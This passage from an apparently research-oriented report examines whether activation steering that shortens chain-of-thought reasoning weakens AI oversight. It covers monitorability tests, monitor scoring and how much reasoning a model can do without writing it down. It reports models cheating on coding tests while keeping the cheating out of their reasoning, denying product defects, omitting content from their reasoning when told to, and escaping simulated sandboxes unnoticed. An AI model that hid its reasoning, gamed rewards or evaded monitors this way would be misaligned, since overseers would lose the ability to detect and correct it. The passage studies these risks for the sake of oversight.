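Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026, *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*) also steer a model that writes its steps. They compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same problems to find neurons (single numbers inside a layer) whose average value was positive in one group and negative in the other. Shifting about 50 of them raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 47.8% to 60.9% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. The percentages fit a test of 23 problems, which would mean the model solved 14 instead of 11. On a larger set of AIME problems, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.7%.

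In this system, a small classifier predicts from the prompt's activations whether the model will fail, and the software steers only if the classifier predicts failure. Steering may therefore be on for one transcript and off for another, so the operator would have to log its use for each question to make auditing possible.

### A logic gain at three tokens

In one comparison, He and colleagues raised accuracy without lengthening the model's answers. They added the averaged vector they had built on GSM8K as Llama-3.1-8B began to answer the three-object logic puzzles from BBH. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 56%. The answers averaged three tokens, with almost no variation, whether or not the model was steered. That is only enough to name an option, so any extra reasoning was unwritten.

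The gain is small in absolute terms. Every accuracy figure for this task is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits a set of 250 puzzles, so the model got 140 right instead of 127, in a single run. Whether chance could explain the gain depends on how many answers changed in each direction, and He and colleagues give only the totals. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 13 wrong answers became right and nothing else changed, but a plausible one if 60 became right and 47 became wrong.

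The same method gained one puzzle for Qwen3-4B and none for Gemma-3-4B. Even for Llama, it recovered only about a fifth of the gain from written reasoning, which brought the model to 77.2% when it wrote 146 tokens. The vector may have changed how often the model picks the first, second or third option without improving its deductions. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help to check this.

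On GSM8K, this vector made the same model write out steps. A vector's effect on the text depends on the task, so an operator can't label it once as triggering or skipping reasoning.

### Syllogisms and a trained guide

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert. Language models tend to reject valid arguments like this one because the conclusion is false. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as that roses are flowers because roses and flowers both need water.

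Maraia and colleagues made an abstract version of each syllogism, with letters in place of the words. They then trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict an activation for an abstract syllogism from the model's activation for the worded one. Training moves the prediction closer to the activation for an abstract syllogism with the same verdict, valid or invalid, and further from the activation for one with the opposite verdict.

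In use, the model reads each syllogism twice. The first reading supplies the Abstractors' input. During the second, the software blends their prediction â into the activations at five or six layers:

a' = (1 − α_t)a + α_t â

The strength α_t grows from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the last token. The vector â is different for every question, unlike a fixed steering vector.

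The researchers score a model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its bias, which is the difference in accuracy between syllogisms where truth and validity agree and those where they conflict. A model with 90% accuracy and a 20-point difference would score 72. On the same English test data, all three models scored higher with steering, when they gave only a verdict, than with CoT. Mistral-7B scored 94.8 with steering and 34.3 with CoT, Gemma-2-9B scored 98.3 and 69.9, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.0 and 81.7.

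The comparison between written and unwritten reasoning favours steering. The Abstractors had trained on correctly labelled syllogisms from the same corpus of 24 logical forms, while the CoT models had no such training and were prompted to be concise and finish within a few sentences. Fine-tuning on labelled examples is a fairer comparison, and it gave 88.1 for Mistral, 98.8 for Gemma and 98.6 for Qwen. Training on the task probably accounts for much of steering's lead over CoT.

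It is also unclear how much the steered pass contributes to the deduction. A classifier that reads the unsteered activations can tell valid from invalid syllogisms about 95% of the time in English. When the researchers trained a separate Abstractor for each verdict and used the correct labels to choose between them, accuracy in widely used languages reached about 100%. Pushing the activations towards the "valid" region seems to be enough to make the model answer "valid". The steered models also did 4% to 17% better than the same models did on the abstract syllogisms. If steering only removed misleading content, they should have done no better than that.

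Most likely, the Abstractor picks up the verdict, or something close to it, from the first pass and steers the model towards it. In that case the deduction happens in the first pass and the trained network, and neither leaves any text. An operator could save â and check whether it lies closer to valid or invalid examples, but this would only repeat the verdict without giving a reason for it.

Written reasoning can show a reader where a model went wrong. In one CoT failure, the premises were that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion was that no birds are cows. The model wrongly called the argument valid, and wrote that a bird can't be a cow because "a bird is not a mammal". That fact isn't in the premises, so a reader can see exactly where the model brought in outside knowledge. A steered model makes this mistake much less often, but when it does, the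 reader sees only a one-word wrong answer.

Steering of this kind also damages other abilities. As the steering strength rises, accuracy falls more steeply on factual school subjects such as geography and biology than on formal logic. An operator would therefore want to turn it on only for suitable questions.

### Rules that run beside the model

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) moves deduction out of the model and into a form that people can read. The system uses SAE features to detect which concepts are active as the model reads, and treats each detected concept as a true statement. A conventional rule engine applies "if… then" rules to these statements until nothing new follows, and the system then steers the model towards the result.

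PrOntoQA, one of the tests, uses invented words so that a model can't rely on what it knows. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, and the model must judge whether the statement "Alex is not fast" is true or false. The rules lead from lempus to vumpus, shumpus, impus and zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The engine follows this chain to derive that Alex is not fast, so the system pushes the model towards "True".

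With this system, Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.0%, 95.6% and 95.3% on problems of one, three and five steps. When it answered directly without the system, it scored about 51% on all three, close to guessing. An R1-distilled model of the same size fell from 80.0% on one-step problems to 64.4% on five-step problems.

The steady 95% reflects how the researchers divided the work. On PrOntoQA, the system received the background facts already converted into rules, while the other models received them as ordinary text. Helff and colleagues also chose the steering directions for "True" and "False" by hand. The language model only had to recognise the concepts in the question and output the answer, and neither task gets harder as the chain of rules gets longer. The result shows that a rule engine can reason reliably for a model, but it is not evidence that steering gets a model to reason internally.

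For oversight, though, this design has an advantage over the others. The detected concepts, the rules and the derived statements can all be logged and printed as a proof. These rules are known to have produced the steering, whereas written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. But a reader of the log can't tell whether the SAE features matched the meaning of the text, or why the model sometimes gives a different answer from the engine. Detection is a weak point. In a separate test on the colours of train cars, the Llama system's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 62.7% when descriptions such as "colored like a tomato" replaced the names of colours.

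Someone also has to supply the system with rules. That is feasible for puzzles and fixed safety policies, but much harder for open-ended work, which Helff and colleagues did not test.

### How far steering replaces the text

The table lists one result from each line of work, ordered by steering's effect on the text. The syllogism scores are bias-adjusted.

| Study and test | Text without steering | Text with steering | Accuracy or score |
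|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: SAE feature, Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17 tokens | 83 tokens, with steps | 24.5% to 73.3% |
| Wu and colleagues: trained vector, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | Written steps | Written steps | 74.6% to 83.5% |
| Dong and colleagues: about 50 neurons, Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Written steps | Written steps | 47.8% to 60.9% |
| Azizi and colleagues: compression vector, R1-distilled Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 3,984 tokens | 1,543 tokens, with steps | 88.8% to 89.0% |
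| He and colleagues: averaged vector, Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles | 3 tokens | 3 tokens | 50.8% to 56.0% |
| Maraia and colleagues: Abstractors, Mistral-7B, syllogisms | Verdict only | Verdict only | 30.2 to 96.1 |
| Helff and colleagues: rule engine, Llama-3.1-8B, five-step deductions | Answer only | Answer, with a log of rules available | 50.3% to 95.3% |

The evidence that steering alone can replace written reasoning on hard tasks is weak. The three rows without written steps cover short logic exercises. Two of those systems rely on a trained network or a rule engine for part of the work, and the third solved 13 more puzzles on one model. The models in those rows wrote no steps before steering either, so steering replaced no written reasoning. On competition mathematics, the steered models still wrote their steps.

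There also seems to be a limit to how much steering can shorten the reasoning. When Azizi and colleagues increased the steering strength on MATH500, the solutions kept getting shorter, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell sharply, even though some written steps remained. The model may have needed the remaining text, or the stronger steering may have disrupted its activations. An operator who uses the method as published would lose between a third and two thirds of the text, and much of that would be checks, doubts and rejected alternatives.

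## What a monitor learns from written reasoning

When steering removes checks, doubts and rejected alternatives from a model's written reasoning, how much a monitor loses depends partly on why the model wrote them. In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a chain of thought to contain information a monitor can use. On hard tasks, a model needs to write out its reasoning because the text serves as its working memory. On easier tasks, it doesn't need to but tends to do so anyway.

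### Needing to write and tending to write

The need to write is the stronger reason to expect a model's reasoning to appear in its text. A plan with many dependent steps, such as copying a model's weights out of a secure network without anyone noticing, is likely to be too long to work out in one pass, so the model has to write some of it in text that people can normally read. Korbak and colleagues point out that this guarantees only that some reasoning appears. The model may write out a difficult but harmless part of the task, while the harmful part is simple enough to leave unwritten. Some dangerous actions may take little reasoning.

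Models' tendency to write out their reasoning covers more cases than their need to do so, but it is easier to lose. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". These remarks don't look necessary for the task. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of CoT monitoring's success so far comes from need and how much from tendency. They also warn that penalizing the length of the reasoning might make a model skip important steps.

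Accuracy hardly changed when Azizi and colleagues' compression vector shortened the models' reasoning, so most of the text it removed was text the models tended to write but didn't need. A vector that improves direct answers would reduce the need for written reasoning, because the model could then solve harder problems without it.

How much a monitor learns also depends on the kind of model. When a prompt asks an ordinary chat model to write out its steps, the steps are part of its reply, and developers train replies to look helpful and harmless. The training of a reasoning model mostly rewards the final answer, so its chain of thought can contain things that training would discourage in a reply. Llama-3.1-8B, which He and colleagues steered into writing out its steps, is a chat model, so its text is probably a less candid record than a reasoning model's text of the same length.

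### Three kinds of test

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed a set of tests for monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the work, which comprises 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint to the question. The monitor has to tell from the transcript whether the hint influenced the answer.
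- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a property of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the reasoning or the actions.

Steering that skips the written steps would weaken some of these tests more than others. In the problem about the pens, a direct answer of "23" doesn't show whether the model copied from an answer key. It doesn't help with a process test either, because every valid method ends in 23. In an outcome-property test, however, the program itself may reveal the cheating. An operator who gives up written reasoning should therefore expect to lose more evidence about how and why a model acted than about what it did.

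Full reasoning text also has gaps. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, but much less so on Scruples, a set of everyday ethical judgements. It used Scruples to test whether a monitor could detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

### Catches, false alarms and hints

The score in these tests multiplies two rates. Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of well-behaved runs that it leaves alone. With invented figures:

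Reasoning visible: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Outputs only: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

A monitor can't score well by flagging every run, because its specificity would be zero. Flagging half of all runs at random gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the outputs-only monitor's score is closer to that than to the score of the monitor that reads the reasoning.

The score doesn't reflect how rare misconduct is. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 involve misconduct. Each monitor would then raise about 50 false alarms. If the monitor reads the reasoning, reviewers check 58 flagged runs and find 8 real cases. If it reads only outputs, they check almost as many runs, 54, but find only 4 real cases.

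Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer without the hint having made any difference. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the correction that Guan and colleagues use:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

corrected sensitivity = min(1, observed sensitivity / R)

Here p₁ is the share of runs with the hint that end in the hinted answer, and p₀ is the same share without the hint. R is the smallest fraction of the hinted answers that the hint could have caused.

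Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint then caused at least 60 of the 80. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags 48 of the 80, so its observed sensitivity is 0.60. Dividing by R (60/80 = 0.75) corrects this to 0.80. A monitor that sees only outputs flags 24 of the 80, so its sensitivity is 0.30 observed and 0.40 corrected.

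This calculation favors the monitor by assuming that every flag falls on one of the 60 runs in which the hint changed the answer. Fu and colleagues derived the opposite limit by assuming that as many flags as possible fall on the other 20.

| Invented example | Reasoning visible | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted answers flagged, out of 80 | 48 | 24 |
| Highest possible sensitivity | 48/60 = 0.80 | 24/60 = 0.40 |
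| Lowest possible sensitivity | 28/60 = 0.47 | 4/60 = 0.07 |
| Score at the highest sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Score at the lowest sensitivity | 0.44 | 0.06 |

In this example, the monitor that reads the reasoning does better even when its lowest possible true score (0.44) is compared with the other monitor's highest (0.38). A smaller measured advantage might disappear in that comparison. The two limits can also move in opposite directions. After one form of training that Fu and colleagues tried, Qwen3.5-4B's upper limit rose by 12.45 points on a test with answer hints, while its lower limit fell by 6.22. Anyone who compares a steered model with an unsteered one on such tests would do well to report both limits.

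### With and without the reasoning

Reading the chain of thought gave monitors a substantial advantage in almost every setting that OpenAI studied. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a side task without the monitor noticing. When the agent was GPT-5, access to its reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was much smaller. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may partly explain this. Monitors also caught the model very often without seeing any reasoning, so there was less room for improvement. An operator therefore loses less by giving up the text when the agent's actions already reveal a lot.

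The relative ability of the agent and the monitor also seems to matter. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. When monitors could not see the reasoning, the ratio between the agent's and monitor's time horizons seemed to predict how often the agent completed the side task undetected. The loss of oversight is likely to be most serious when a steered model is more capable than its monitor.

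Longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and OpenAI found that letting the monitor reason for longer also helps, especially when the monitor can read the chain of thought. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the capability of a larger model from the same family that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of using the smaller model this way, which is mainly extra computing, a "monitorability tax". An operator who uses steering to shorten the reasoning saves computing but leaves the monitor less text to read.

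Longer reasoning is not reliably easier to monitor, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. It also found that allowing models a longer context during training sometimes reduced the gains in monitorability, even when performance improved. Counting the tokens that steering removes is therefore a poor substitute for running a monitor on the model's output with and without steering.

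If a transcript contains too little reasoning, a monitor can ask the model for more. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with the original prompt, reasoning and answer still in context. In these preliminary tests, the questions improved monitorability, especially for models that had thought only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning that the model wrote before replying, and monitors that saw only the reply improved less. The method might also help with a steered model. But a model that answered in three tokens would have no earlier reasoning to consult, and its account could be a plausible reconstruction.

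### Legibility and coverage of a steered answer

Google DeepMind has proposed a measure that takes fewer resources and needs no planted misconduct. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output.

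They grade only correct answers to hard problems. The model may not have used the written reasoning to answer an easy problem, and when it fails a problem, the reasoning may be muddled only because the problem was too hard for it.

To check the grader, the researchers removed parts of good solutions. They started with a chemistry problem and deleted more and more of the derivation by hand. On larger sets of problems, they removed random paragraphs or had a model find and remove an important step. Coverage fell, while the legibility of the remaining text often stayed high. Unedited reasoning from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 95% of the maximum on both measures.

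The pens problem is easier than the problems this measure is meant for, but it shows how steering would change the grades. The three written sums would score 4 on both measures. The shortened answer "84, 69, 23" is readable, and a reader can work out where each number came from, so its coverage might be 3. The answer "23" contains no intermediate step, so its coverage would be 0. The one-word syllogism verdicts and the three-token answers to logic puzzles would also score 0 for coverage.

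Coverage is much less sensitive to the loss of doubts and alternatives, because it depends only on whether the chain of thought includes the steps that lead to the answer. In its steered solution to the problem about two even numbers, QwQ-32B still solves the equation and checks the result. That solution would probably get full marks, even though steering removed the remark about what the problem's authors expect. A high grade also doesn't show that the model used the steps it wrote.

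### What compression cost and how much training restored

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what happened to legibility and coverage when they shortened a model's reasoning. They used training, not steering, and the model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For each question, the model produced eight responses. If all eight were correct, any response longer than the median lost some of its reward:

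penalty = (ℓ − ℓ_med) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_med)

Here ℓ is the length of the response, and ℓ_med and ℓ_max are the median and maximum lengths in the group. If the median is 1,000 tokens and the maximum is 2,000, a response of 1,500 tokens loses half the reward for a correct answer.

The researchers combined the two grades into one monitorability score, √(legibility × coverage), with a maximum of 4. The table gives the average scores after 100 and 200 steps of compression training. The last two columns show how a second round of training, aimed at monitorability, changed the 200-step model. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of exam questions.

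| Test | Before | 100 steps | 200 steps | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the average chain of thought shrank by two thirds, from about 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by only 8%. This is similar to the largest cut in length that Azizi and colleagues achieved by steering. The score reflects only the steps that lead to the answer. The questions also involved no misconduct, so the result can't show how many hints of cheating the cut would have removed.

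The second round of training rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. For each prompt x, the model produces n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o, and pair i receives the reward

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Here π is the probability the model gives to the output, and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares the output's probability after its own chain of thought with its probability averaged over all the chains of thought in the group.

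Suppose a single-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of three others. The average across all four is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because a reader would learn no more about the output from its own chain of thought than from the others. Direct answers would all get zero for the same reason, so the method can improve thin reasoning but needs some text to start from.

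A model could earn this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far the model's outputs may change for a given chain of thought. They also focus training on the least informative texts, so the model can't raise its average by improving those that were already good.

On GPQA-Diamond, this training brought the score back to about 3.66 but lost a fifth of the token savings. Two other judge models also rated the reasoning as improved. But a plain reward for each extra token was also competitive in this experiment, so letting the model write more may repair much of the damage from compression.

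In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests while keeping the cheating out of its text. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After training with their method, it caught 37.4% of the cheating that remained, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Length did not explain the improvement, because a model trained simply to write more produced chains of thought of nearly the same length, about 233 tokens compared with 237, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

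A third model, for customer support, had learned to deny product defects. The training raised the monitor's catch rate from 39.5% to 93.1%, while the average chain of thought stayed at a little over 120 tokens. Short reasoning can therefore be very informative if it covers the right things. Developers have so far chosen compression vectors for brevity and accuracy, not for whether the reasoning covers those things.

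An operator could train a model for monitorability and then steer it to write less. Anwar and colleagues did not test this combination, and a steering vector that suppresses restatement and doubt might undo part of the improvement in monitorability.

### Few alarms in spite of frequent cheating

Counting suspicious remarks can give a false picture of a model's behaviour. Baker and colleagues (2025, cited by Anwar and colleagues) found that a model trained against a CoT monitor can learn to keep behaving badly while making this harder to recognise in the text. One such behaviour is reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

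Anwar and colleagues used this kind of pressure to produce their coding model. Before they repaired its reasoning, it cheated in 86.3% of runs, but fewer than 2% of all runs raised an alarm. Anyone who tracked only the alarms would have thought the model almost always did the task properly.

A steering vector acts only while the model runs, unlike training against a monitor, which changes the model's weights. But vectors such as SEAL's, which suppress reflection and changes of approach, remove the kind of sentence in which a model might mention a shortcut. If steering reduces the number of flagged transcripts, the operator needs to check the model's actions independently to find out whether misconduct has also become rarer.

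Training can have this effect even when it never rewards or penalises the reasoning directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. And since each token depends on the earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning before it. A steering vector trained by rewarding outputs could also make the model's reasoning look safe.

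### An incomplete record

A sceptic could argue that replacing written reasoning loses less than its defenders suggest, because it was never a complete record. Korbak and colleagues agree that reasoning traces are incomplete and warn that harmless-looking text can create a false sense of safety. Anwar and colleagues cite work in which models left out things that influenced their answers, failed to mention reward hacks or justified decisions after the fact.

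But an incomplete record can still be good evidence. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, and GPT-5's reasoning didn't have to be complete to raise the catch rate by more than 50 points in METR's tests. The objection is stronger for clean transcripts, which were never sound proof of good behaviour. The absence of a plan is weak evidence of honesty, and it becomes weaker as steering shortens the text. An operator who uses reasoning to find cases for review would still lose a lot without it.

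The sceptic's case is also getting stronger as models improve. In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two of its large training runs. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. It relies on two imperfect proxies: how much a model can do without writing and how well it can control what it writes.

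UK AISI reached a similar view in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网科技, they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words, and the institute gives no estimate of how often they do it in ordinary use. If the trend continues, steering newer models will take away less evidence, because their unsteered reasoning will already reveal less.

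### Monitoring by actions alone

Without written reasoning, a monitor has to rely mainly on an agent's actions, and monitoring actions is becoming less reliable too. In one UK AISI experiment, the monitor saw only the actions of models trying to escape simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach.

凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and a newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

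These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it would do in normal use.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the missing text from that of the model's skill. Separating them would require giving a second monitor the same runs with the reasoning included. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations, so a monitor that sees only actions can still catch misconduct that takes elaborate steps. Simpler escapes were harder to catch, and a model is also most likely to be able to plan those without writing anything down.

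## How much reasoning a model can do without writing

A transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to produce a token, so it may be able to plan a simple escape, but not a complicated one, without writing anything down. Google DeepMind and the AI safety group Redwood Research have each estimated this limit. Their work suggests that the amount of reasoning that steering could hide depends much more on the model than on the steering vector.

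### Steps that have to wait for one another

A transformer does a lot of arithmetic for each token, but it does most of it in parallel. It can add eight numbers with seven additions in three rounds, first adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last two. Only the rounds have to happen in order. In the problem about the pens, the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication, and the division needs the result of the subtraction, so working in parallel doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

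The number of layers limits how long a chain of reasoning steps can get in one pass, but a model can extend the chain over more passes by writing. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote 83 tokens under steering, the whole chain could be up to 83 times as long as in one pass, but the longest stretch hidden from a reader was still a single pass.

### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a poor unit for measuring that hidden stretch, because two designs can fit very different amounts of computation into one layer. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth instead, a measure from complexity theory. They break a network's calculation into gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a function f is

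Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

The depth of a calculation is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, measured in the circuit that keeps this path shortest. A needlessly long circuit therefore doesn't increase the depth. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but the depth is three because pairs can be added at the same time. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of precomputed answers could replace any calculation.

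The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read:

opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u)

Here f_u computes u from the readable points that feed into it. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so f_u is one pass through the layers. If the model fed its activations into the next pass without turning them into a token, the two passes would form a single computation about twice as deep, with no readable point in between.

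Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights side by side (1), adds them in pairs (2) and replaces negatives (1), which makes 4.
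- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The upper bound is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the same method gives a bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490 steps, and doubling the text adds only 8. The bound for the largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, is 11,662.

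These steps are elementary arithmetic, so 4,490 of them amount to far fewer than 4,490 inferences. Adding up 1,152 weighted numbers takes about 11 steps, and the model does this several times in every layer.

Complexity theory gives some reason to think that limited depth restricts planning. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, including planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. But the theory describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so an overseer can't use it to determine which plans a particular model can make in one pass.

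### A standard for readable text

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point in the model's computation is readable. The first is to test whether people or monitors can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The second is to ask what training optimised that point to do, since training a model to imitate human text favours using words in their human senses.

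*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written for Redwood Research, turns the second idea into a set of rules. A point counts as readable if the model learned in its first stage of training to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw activations, or modified the model to treat ordinary tokens as a code for other data. They also must not have used backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust each earlier number, to tune the tokens themselves to be more useful to later layers.

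Anyone who knows a model's design, training recipe and intended use can apply these rules before training starts. The drawback is that the resulting measure, which Sheffield and colleagues call NLS depth, does not reflect how well the text informs a reader. A chain of thought still counts as readable even if training has garbled it or developers have heavily penalised its length. The compression vectors that removed up to two thirds of a model's text would leave its NLS depth unchanged. A low NLS depth means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but a monitor may still learn little from that text.

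The gates differ too. Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit values and set a limit of 10²⁶ gates. This lets them merge steps that the Google DeepMind calculation counts separately. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B starts with the 22 layers in which each token draws on at most 512 others:

| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Prepare the inputs to attention (sums of 1,152 numbers) | 10 |
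| Compare tokens with one another (sums of 256 products) | 9 |
| Scale the results and apply the exponential function | 2 |
| Combine information from 512 tokens | 10 |
| Divide by the total weight | 1 |
| Convert the result back (sums of 1,024 numbers) | 10 |
| Normalise it and add it to the activation | 3 |
| Process each token separately (the layer's second half) | 28 |
| Total | 73 |

Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs would normally take 11 rounds. The model stores its numbers in 16 bits, so two fit into each 32-bit value and the first round can combine four at once, which saves a round. The other four layers draw on all 32,768 tokens and need 6 more steps each. Choosing the output token takes 32. The bound is

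22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half the depth of 4,490 that the other method gives for the same model, so depths from the two methods can't be compared. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies which keep their model designs secret report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, calculated the same way.

For a standard transformer, they give a rough formula, L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the activation vectors and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 tokens of text, this comes to 32 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 2,400.

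### DiffusionGemma, counted two ways

One Google model has both a very high and a fairly ordinary depth, depending on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma doesn't write one token after another. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector:

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token in its vocabulary, and e is the vector that represents that token at the model's input. If the model gives "boxes" a probability of 0.6 and "crates" 0.4, the token shows only one of these words, but the vector formed from p and e represents both.

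*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth both with and without assuming that people can read what passes between rounds.

| Model | Upper bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary counterpart | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, rounds readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, rounds unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

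The highest figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth would be about a third of that figure, which is still about nine or ten times Gemma 4's.

To find out which assumption fits, the researchers reduced the vectors by keeping the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only of tokens above 3%, and evening out the rest. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. A short list of tokens is therefore enough to pass between rounds.

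On 800 prompts from real users, most of the tokens that passed the probability cut-off matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. The lists of eight contained many arbitrary tokens, because the model was often almost certain of one word and the other seven hardly mattered. Monitors did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4, which is more direct evidence for the lower figure. Engels and colleagues warn that these results depend on the model's design and training, and that heavy reinforcement learning might make the vectors harder to read.

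Under Redwood's rules, DiffusionGemma still has high depth because the vectors aren't tokens. The rules are meant for use before anyone has a trained model to examine, so they can't take such experiments into account.

Small differences between these bounds deserve little weight, because the software measures a model as its programmers wrote it, and they don't write it to keep the longest path short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, probably have lower depth than other models. Their example had a bound of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B with the same software. But Gemma 4 26B A4B, also a mixture of experts, has a bound well above the 13,750 of Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parts for each token.

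### What a constant vector can add

Most of the vectors in the steering experiments were the same for every question, so they can't contain intermediate results for a new problem. The same is true of the averaged vector of Wu and colleagues. A vector built from the test questions could in principle store something about their answers, which is one reason to test on questions that weren't used to build it.

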